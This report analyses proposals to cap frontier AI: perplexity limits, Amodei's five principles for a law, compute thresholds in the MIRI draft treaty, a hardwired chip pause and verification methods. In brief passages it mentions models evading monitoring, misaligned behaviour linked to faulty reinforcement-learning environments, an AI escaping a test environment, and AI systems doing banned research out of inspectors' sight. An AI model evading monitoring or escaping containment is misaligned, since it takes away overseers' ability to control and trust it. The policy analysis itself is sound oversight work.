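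Even with a value, laboratories would struggle to compare their results. Pachocki acknowledges that they use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. Mint's *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the proposal, adds that perplexity scores are comparable only if the models also split text into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models each give a short sentence a total probability of 1 in 100. If the first splits the sentence into two tokens and the second into four, their log-perplexities are 2.30 and 1.15. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the sentence equally well.

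Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict the company's internal code, which outsiders presumably can't use to repeat the measurement. Such a test would also favour a model trained mainly on code over one trained mainly on novels. A neutral body could test everyone's models on a secret collection of texts, but the laboratories would have to agree on its contents and the body would have to keep it out of their training data.

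Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own curve in return and named three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. IT之家 reported his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score:

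| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's two other objections concern how companies would respond. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported his view that a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pre-training alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring,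 and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and the capability scores are Anthropic's own, but Pachocki had already conceded the main point. His essay notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's ability without reducing its perplexity. He also did not suggest using perplexity alone. Neither man has settled which measurement should determine whether a company must stop training when the measurements disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3. A drafter could require training to stop when any measurement crosses its limit, which is strict but hard to evade, or let an independent panel decide.

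Despite these objections, perplexity has a practical advantage because developers can measure it during pre-training. Kaplan himself calls it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be. A limit on perplexity could therefore stop a run before the model is finished, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a model that can already follow instructions.

### Amodei's principles for a law

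On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief executive published his own plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that frontier AI legislation should rest on five principles, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* described them in detail:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
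- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
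- The agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power, but he gives no values for them, a gap his plan shares with OpenAI's. He does say who would decide, and under his plan regulators could stop a company that refused to cooperate. OpenAI asks for shared standards and says every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same pledge.

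The waiting period is the most exact part of the plan, though it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types of limit. It lets companies train a model of any size but restricts one use of it for a time. Because the period is measured in days, it doesn't require agreement on a scale of intelligence, but somebody must still decide whether a model is "much more capable" than the last one.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check it. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work and are therefore exempt. The same critic points out that outsiders never saw the original start date of the training run Anthropic says it has delayed. Evaluators inside the company could check such dates, but only if the law entitled them to the records.

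Amodei's November plan is for legislation and would need considerable changes to serve as a treaty. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down enough for risk prevention to catch up. It proposed coordinating with China on safety while keeping US controls on chip exports. The November plan would also limit China's remote access to data centres. A Chinese negotiator might welcome the incident reports but object to any measure related to chips.

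In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, questions Amodei's premise that careful work can make the risks very small. He says Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. If Amodei is wrong, researchers might spend 90 days examining a model and still not understand it.

### Computing power

A limit on computing power avoids most of these measurement problems, because a FLOP is the same in every laboratory. Whether computing power is the right thing to limit depends mainly on how closely it still tracks danger. The next section examines a draft of such a cap and most of the difficulties with its numbers.

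The link between training compute and capability appears to be weakening. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). As Scholefield and colleagues note, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs at 10^26. That threshold, which would have covered only exceptional models in 2023, would now miss several of the best.

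Perplexity may have faults, but a staff member at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, makes a fair argument for it. They think it would be a much better measure than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the comment and agrees that loss is a good candidate for one of several measures.

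Computing power has a gap similar to the one Kaplan found in perplexity. Researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training or also the computation used later, in reinforcement learning and inference. If a cap covered only pre-training, a company could comply and put the rest of its computing power into the later stages.

### Limits that start on a trigger

An agreement can make its limits conditional. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose, would begin with supervision and let officials order a halt if they found enough danger. Two of the three authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation.

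Under the proposed treaty, a developer that wanted to train a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of the model, the company's information security and the way its managers handle risk. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the process and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The computing threshold would therefore determine only which models are audited, and a model above it could still go ahead if its risk was judged acceptable.

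This treaty is easier for a government to sign than a ban, because the government may never have to stop anything. But it relies on the same immature tests as capability thresholds, and once the auditors reported, states would have to decide together what "unacceptable" means while one of them had an expensive model half-finished. A company that stopped at that point would also keep a partly trained model, which someone could steal or continue to train in secret. Some other proposals in the same review add fixed upper limits. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models above one limit, and nobody could develop them above a higher one.

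Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked think tank in Beijing, said in September 2026 that he preferred response levels to fixed red lines. A hypothetical agreement based on that principle might require governments to consult each other when a model first shows a worrying ability, to admit outside testers if the ability grows, and to suspend work on the model if it escapes control. Governments wouldn't have to agree beforehand on a single threshold for stopping work. They could also respond to a minor breach without abandoning the agreement.

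A problem with response levels is that someone has to declare when the situation has moved from one level to the next. A government whose company was ahead would have a reason to dispute each declaration, and the company could keep working during the dispute. Drafters could reduce the delay by tying each level to an observable event, such as an AI's confirmed escape from a test environment, and by making the response automatic unless the parties agree otherwise. Given Liu's preference, an American draft consisting only of absolute prohibitions may face objections in Beijing even from people who share its aims.

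### The hardwired pause

The most ambitious recent proposal limits chips. In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. It would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years. Two of the authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus, and they and a Berkeley economist defended it in an article in Mint. It has four parts:

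1. Chipmakers stop producing "training-capable" chips, the kind that fill today's largest data centres.
2. They produce inference-only chips instead. These run existing models quickly but restrict the operations needed to train new ones, and they could also refuse to run any model that hadn't passed safety standards.
3. Governments register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody is training frontier models on them. As the new chips become plentiful, owners retire the old ones.
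4. With enough cooperation, states could set up internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training-capable chips for work they had declared openly.

One possible design for an inference-only chip builds the parameters of a single approved model permanently into the circuits, so the chip could not train anything. Few customers want such a chip today because it would be useless once a better model came out. Demand would probably grow if frontier models stopped changing.

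The plan relies on an unusually concentrated industry. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it gets its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Fithian argues that a handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. If they could do that by monitoring a few factories, they wouldn't need to watch every programmer, which answers an objection raised in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote for OpenAI that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, because building it was getting cheaper and more people were trying.

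The article estimates that a pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. It makes three assumptions, each of which could be wrong: that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm the other is doing so; that governments can find nearly all existing chips; and that methods for checking how owners use them will mature in time.

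#### Cost

Companies would lose whatever future models might have earned, and the public would lose the benefits of those models. The authors accept this and write that slowing AI is the point of the plan. They reply that people could keep using existing models and so keep the economic benefits of inference. That is a reasonable answer for customers, but it would be less reassuring to laboratories and chipmakers whose value depends on the next generation of models, and they would probably lobby hard against the plan. The authors also admit that the owners of the approved models might become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

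#### Existing chips

A ban on chip production does not cover chips that companies already own. Fithian expects to find these through paperwork because a US business that buys $10 million worth of computers, for example, will normally tell the tax authorities to claim the deduction. But a government that wanted to keep a secret reserve could alter its own records, and the authors acknowledge that a pause might not hold without a sufficiently complete census of chips.

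They claim that a cheat would need too many chips to hide, not that a census would find every chip. According to Fithian, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over perhaps four to six months. They estimate that passing today's frontier by a significant margin would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The cheat would also have to persuade the world that the chips were being used for something else.

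McCandlish's figure, published two months later, makes this less reassuring. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the rate assumed earlier in this report, 20,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. A census that could reliably detect 100,000 missing chips might overlook 20,000. The figure covers only single training runs, and a developer also needs chips for earlier experiments, so a cheat would need more than 20,000 chips, but possibly far fewer than Fithian's example suggests.

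#### Gains in training efficiency

If better methods make training more efficient by a factor g each year, a given level of ability will need fewer chips after n years:

chips needed = chips needed today ÷ g^n

Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If training efficiency rose by half each year, someone could train an equally capable model with about 13,000 chips after five years and about 1,700 after ten. If efficiency doubled each year, the figures would be about 3,100 and 100. These rates are illustrative, but they show why the authors tie the length of the pause to efficiency. The authors concede that cheating may become easier to hide as training methods improve.

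A pause might slow improvements in training efficiency, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But it would still allow inference, so existing models could keep working on the problem. Pachocki thinks AI systems could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, though he adds that pre-training research depends more on experiments than mathematics does. The scientific preserves might also weaken the pause if scientists there published a more efficient training method that violators could use elsewhere. Drafters should probably restrict research on training efficiency at these sites, or at least restrict its publication.

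#### Chinese consent

The full ten-year plan requires China to take part. Holliday says the United States could pause alone for a while, which might encourage Chinese interest. Fithian adds that other countries could considerably slow a superpower that refused to pause, because China still doesn't have the whole supply chain at home, but he thinks imposing a pause would be much harder than agreeing on one. He says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. That makes secret Chinese cheating less likely, but it may also make consent harder to get. A freeze would leave American companies with the best models and China with an unfinished chip industry, and Beijing could see it as another form of export control.

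The article argues that neither government needs to trust the other, because both would be playing a repeated game in which a state that cheated for an immediate gain could lose more when the agreement collapsed. This deters cheating only if each government expects the other to detect it in time and gives enough weight to future losses. The article concedes that policymakers may lack the patience. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan, but that it could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks began to cripple critical infrastructure.

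Beijing might be more willing to discuss the plan if it guaranteed China access to approved models and inference-only chips, and an equal share in running the scientific preserves. Its drafters don't discuss such terms in their public explanations. Amodei's insistence on export controls shows how much resistance the offer of chips would meet in the United States.

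## Writing a compute cap: a draft treaty worked through

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, wrote the most complete draft of a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons for each and on older treaties that did something similar. The researchers want to postpone superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They concede that no government is ready to sign, and they offer the text for leaders to use if that changes.

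A second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and appears on the If Anyone Builds It website. The two versions have the same training thresholds but very different institutions. The website's writers caution that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

### Purpose and parties

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so the promise also covers activities that "materially advance" towards it. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stay out, which would give those countries a reason to join.

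Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so the draft includes a presumption that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that exceeded the limits to make a better translation program could not use its good intentions as a defence. In practice, the treaty relies almost entirely on the computing limits.

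The paper expects the United States and China to lead and most other countries to follow. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. The paper suggests copying Taiwan's position on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

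### The training thresholds

Article IV sorts training by the total FLOP used:

| Size of the run | Rule in the paper |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Above 10^22 FLOP (the "Monitored Threshold") | A report beforehand, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP (the "Strict Threshold") | Forbidden |
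| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP (the "Strict Post-training Threshold") | Forbidden |

The report must include all training code and data. A technical body keeps a whitelist of approved methods. It can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

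The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the cap at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with the methods of 2025, and because it leaves some room for those methods to improve. The cap was already slightly below the frontier when they wrote. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in training. The drafters compare this to the naval limits of 1922, which forced the powers that agreed to them to scrap existing warships. They describe all their numbers as best guesses.

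The separate limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. Nobody can take back the published parameters, but governments could stop anyone from using large amounts of computation to improve these models.

Article IV has a gap because it limits each run but does not require successive runs to be added together. A developer could put one model through 100 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, report none of them, and apply 9 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Another article restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, but that closes the gap only indirectly. A drafter could instead count all the computation that has gone into a model and the models it was derived from.

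The paper defines a FLOP more carefully. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers 32, 16 or 8 bits long, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. The definition counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

### Chip clusters

A training limit is hard to enforce if anyone can assemble a large computer unnoticed. Article V therefore covers any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a task together.

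Parties would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to move all such clusters into declared facilities, where monitors could check how the clusters were being used. Large data centres could stay where they are. A small firm might have to send its chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, but it would still own them. Other articles would require new chips to be tracked from the factory onwards.

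Article II covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and Article V exempts those of fewer than 16, so neither applies to a cluster of exactly 16. The gap is easy to correct, but a government that wanted to hide some chips would notice it too. According to a note in the If Anyone Builds It text, 16 is twice the limit that the book called clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues accept that it may have to come down to eight.

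### The agency and its voting

In the paper, an Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first two members are the United States and China. It decides by consensus. The council may invite other parties to its discussions, but they have no vote unless it admits them as members. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the council appoints for four years. The website text instead has an International Superintelligence Agency that looks more like a UN body.

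| Matter | Paper | Website text |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first, by consensus | 15 members, mostly by majority: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Role of other parties | Consultation | An annual conference with one vote each |
| Approval of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Written, from both countries' inspectors | 30 days' silence counts as approval, but the agency can extend the period |
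| List of approved techniques | Yes | No |
| Exceptions to the training limits | Technical body, subject to either country's veto | Two-thirds of the council |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Consensus of the council | Majority of the council |
| Amendments | Consensus of the council | Any party can block them |
| Measure of a chip cluster | Computing speed or memory | Computing speed |

Washington and Beijing would probably accept the paper's arrangement more readily, since neither could be outvoted. It would require much more of other countries. A country such as India or Brazil would accept limits on its companies and inspections of its data centres, and the two leading powers could then amend the agreement without its consent. Either power could also refuse an inspection on its own territory, which it couldn't do alone under the website's majority rule.

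The paper argues that requiring consensus protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes them just as hard to tighten. The Director-General can lower a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Training methods keep improving, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year. A drafter worried about deadlock could instead have the threshold fall each year unless the council agreed to hold it.

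### The 2023 forerunner

The figure of 10^24 FLOP dates back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above that level. Above a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules.

The 2023 ban was much wider. It covered the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit, whereas the MIRI draft lets people keep using the models they have. It also prohibited human-level AI at any amount of computing power, but included no test for when a system had reached that level.

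Other parts were unfinished. The parties would have negotiated an enforcement agency after joining. The treaty would have entered into force 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could have activated it, even if neither had a frontier developer. Miotti also defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers do much of their training with shorter numbers, so a company could have argued that most of its computation didn't count, an argument the MIRI definition rules out.

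*Taking control* (2023), a policy plan that cites Miotti's treaty, suggested that the United States and Britain adopt national caps immediately. It envisaged most major AI powers signing the treaty by November 2024, a year after Britain's AI Safety Summit, but none has signed.

### How long a forbidden run takes

The training limit and the cluster limit have to fit together. If the permitted clusters were too large, someone could complete a forbidden run on chips that nobody was watching. The time needed is:

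seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, 1,000 chips together perform 4 × 10^17. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen chips would take about 156 million seconds, or about five years. Scher and colleagues use a faster rate of about 10^15 per chip, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their maximum speed. They call this realistic but optimistic.

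| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the authors' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 289 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 hours |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could pass the reporting threshold in a few weeks without telling anyone, but would need years to reach the forbidden level, which is roughly the intended result. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is much more serious because it could finish a forbidden run within a month. According to the proposal, clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but it is unclear whether clusters of 1,000 are.

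The bottom row concerns chips that everyone knows about. A government that expelled the monitors from a very large data centre could exceed the cap the same day, leaving other governments little warning. It would not immediately have superintelligence, since 10^24 FLOP is a cautious limit, far below today's frontier runs. Destroying the chips would lengthen the warning to perhaps a decade or more, but the drafters decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI services.

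### How quickly the cap erodes

The gains in training efficiency that would undermine a hardwired pause also weaken a cap fixed in FLOP. If efficiency again improves by a factor g each year, a run at the cap is worth this much after n years:

equivalent FLOP = 10^24 × g^n

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the cap. If efficiency triples each year, then after about 2.7 years (ln 20 ÷ ln 3) the largest permitted run will match what a run of that size could achieve with the methods in use when the cap began. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, that will take about 1.7 years. The resulting model would be better than GPT-4, because methods have already improved a good deal since GPT-4 was trained.

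How fast efficiency improves is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year, from earlier work by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar figures: Epoch estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year; Dario Amodei guesses about fourfold; and Gundlach and colleagues estimate threefold. The last figure is indirect evidence about training, because *The Price of Progress* (2025) inferred it from the falling cost of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

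Newer work tends to give higher estimates of efficiency gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that required computation falls by several times each year, "possibly even ten times or more". It also warns that the estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change a result almost tenfold.

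The highest figure comes from MIRI's own *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far and finds that the computation needed halves every two months. This is arguably the right kind of measure for a cap, because anyone working under one would be trying to match models that already exist. But the result depends on weights that the analyst chose subjectively, and MIRI has an interest in showing that caps quickly lose their effect.

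| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until a run at the cap is worth 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Years until it is worth 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 0.7 | 1.1 |

All of these rates come from a period when developers kept using more computing power, which a cap would end. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the benefits of better methods depend heavily on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, the gain might be only about 20-fold. At larger sizes, most of the measured gain came from adopting the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that past gains would have looked much smaller if training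 runs had not grown.

A cap might therefore slow its own erosion. Relying on this would be unwise, since the experiments don't show what would happen at 10^24, which is a hundred million times larger than 10^16. A drafter should probably plan for a factor between three and ten, and require someone to measure the actual factor. Article XIII of the MIRI draft provides for this by allowing the technical body to test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds.

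### Why the draft restricts research

As efficiency improvements erode the cap, drafters can either lower it or slow the improvements. Miotti chose to lower it through yearly reviews. If efficiency triples each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP after three years, and to 10^22 after a little over four. 16 chips could perform 10^22 FLOP in a week or two.

The permitted cluster would also have to shrink, from sixteen chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor single chips and, before long, home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

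They chose to restrict research instead, partly because progress comes in jumps as well as steadily. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or around two years' progress at the usual rate. A jump like that might give governments no warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI that needs far less computing power than today's methods, and a compute cap would do little to stop it.

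Article VIII of the paper restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation needed;
- ways to spread training across many sites to avoid monitoring, or to get around the thresholds;
- advances in making AI-relevant chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

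An international research division would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning open to monitoring, or prohibited. Parties would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The If Anyone Builds It version goes further by restricting any improvement in the abilities or efficiency of frontier models, however small, and all research on kinds of AI other than machine learning.

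#### The cost to science

The authors acknowledge that scientists would lose better general-purpose models they might otherwise have used, but argue that the restrictions leave most useful work alone. The draft permits and encourages research on AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities. The authors hope the damage outside AI will be negligible.

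That seems optimistic about chips. According to the draft's notes, some of the processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so a ban on advances in "AI-relevant" manufacturing could hold back ordinary electronics. The line between general and specific AI may also be hard to draw, since a model may reason better about proteins because it reasons better about everything.

#### Free inquiry

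A state that forbids people to teach or publish an idea needs a very good reason. The paper acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea and expresses no enthusiasm for it, but argues that it is necessary. AI abilities grow through both more computing power and better methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

They also cite precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. American officials can order inventors to keep a patent application secret. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

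These cases show that governments and scientists have accepted such limits, but not that the limits would work for AI, as the authors acknowledge. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the atomic secrecy rule violates free speech. Another of their examples, the US controls on encryption, lasted only until 1996. Nuclear research also depended on rare materials and large installations, whereas someone can work out a better training method with a notebook and a few chips.

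Critics also worry about how governments would use the power to enforce such a ban. Officials would interview researchers and monitor where they worked, and under the website version they would also track researchers' whereabouts. The authors accept that a government could abuse this power. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This reply will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is fairly likely, because anyone who doubts it will weigh a definite loss of freedom against a speculative danger.

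#### Vagueness

A researcher cannot know in advance whether an experiment will improve a model "significantly" or cut its costs "dramatically". The website version is clearer because it covers every improvement, but it would catch thousands of harmless projects. The paper's version is narrower, so it leaves more to judgement. It gives that task to the research division, which would interpret the categories, answer scientists' questions and revise the boundaries as the field changed. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the rule is clear because any method not on the whitelist is forbidden.

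The division would help a large laboratory more than a student without legal help. A drafter could add a deadline for replies and protect anyone who had asked in good faith and was waiting for an answer. The draft requires each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries of restricted material, but it does not guarantee that those who report them will escape punishment.

#### Whether a cap needs a research limit

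Whether a compute cap also needs limits on research depends on how long it is meant to last. A government that wanted two years to prepare safety rules could start with a cap alone and accept that it would weaken. A cap meant to last for decades would almost certainly need research limits as well, because even a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would make each FLOP worth about 59,000 times as much after ten years. The parties could also begin with the cap, measure efficiency every year, and add research limits only if the gain exceeded an agreed rate, though the MIRI draft does not include this option. Research would be unrestricted at first, but by the time the limits took effect, researchers would already have published the methods that triggered them.

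### What the cap would stop in 2026

The cap would end the training of new frontier models. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, but 10^26 is 100 times the cap. Many less advanced models would also exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively.

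The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token shows how the cap would affect smaller developers:

| Hypothetical training run | FLOP | Status under the paper's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | Free |
| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
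| Further training of a trillion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| Further training of the same model on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^23 | Forbidden |

The last two rows matter to companies that only want to maintain their existing products. They could freely make small corrections to a model, but a large reinforcement learning programme would be illegal. A data centre with 20,000 chips would use up the allowance of 10^23 FLOP in about three and a half hours.

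Other ordinary activities would stop or need permission. A university with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would have to declare them. Chip companies could no longer release a more efficient AI processor every year or two, and academics could not publish a training method that greatly reduced costs.

People could still use the AI services they have now. They would have lost most of them under Miotti's draft, which would have made it illegal to own or run any model above 10^24 FLOP.

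That freedom to run existing models is also the most dated part of the MIRI draft. The draft said that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence simply by running. It warned that if developers had already trained a model that could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would have to control inference too, by more intrusive means. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies wrote that those companies think they may be close to that point. The research ban would apply to work done by AI systems, but interviews and employment records are of little use for checking whether those systems are doing banned research. Anyone who took up this draft now would need to add an article on what existing models may do.

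## Writing the verification provisions

A draft limit on frontier AI has to let each party find out where the others' AI chips are, what the chips are doing, and whether anyone is continuing forbidden research. MIRI's draft needs all three because it caps training and bans research that would weaken the cap. Verification would have to start almost from nothing. War on the Rocks points out that the dialogue and incident channel Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 have no means of verification or enforcement.

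Three studies cover most of the available methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024; released more widely in June 2025) assumes that the cheater is a state with first-rate security services and billions of dollars to spend. Its standard is that verification should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft, in about 29 days, and meeting the standard would stretch that to about eight years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on large-scale training and use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for policing a research ban.

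| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Who made, bought and holds each chip | Older chips that nobody declares | The data exist in part; a registry would take under a year |
| Satellite and power data | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is doing | Yes |
| Inspectors at declared sites | How many chips are there and whether they stay | Undeclared sites | Yes, if the host agrees |
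| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects | Projects whose staff keep quiet | Yes |
| Devices on chips and networks | Where a chip is and what kind of work it does | Chips without the device | Mostly not |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart rate a chip registry as highly feasible. Data-centre operators would report which chips they own and where they keep them, and would update the entry after every sale. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. The machines that print them are also hard to move discreetly. According to Mint, shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring such equipment could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

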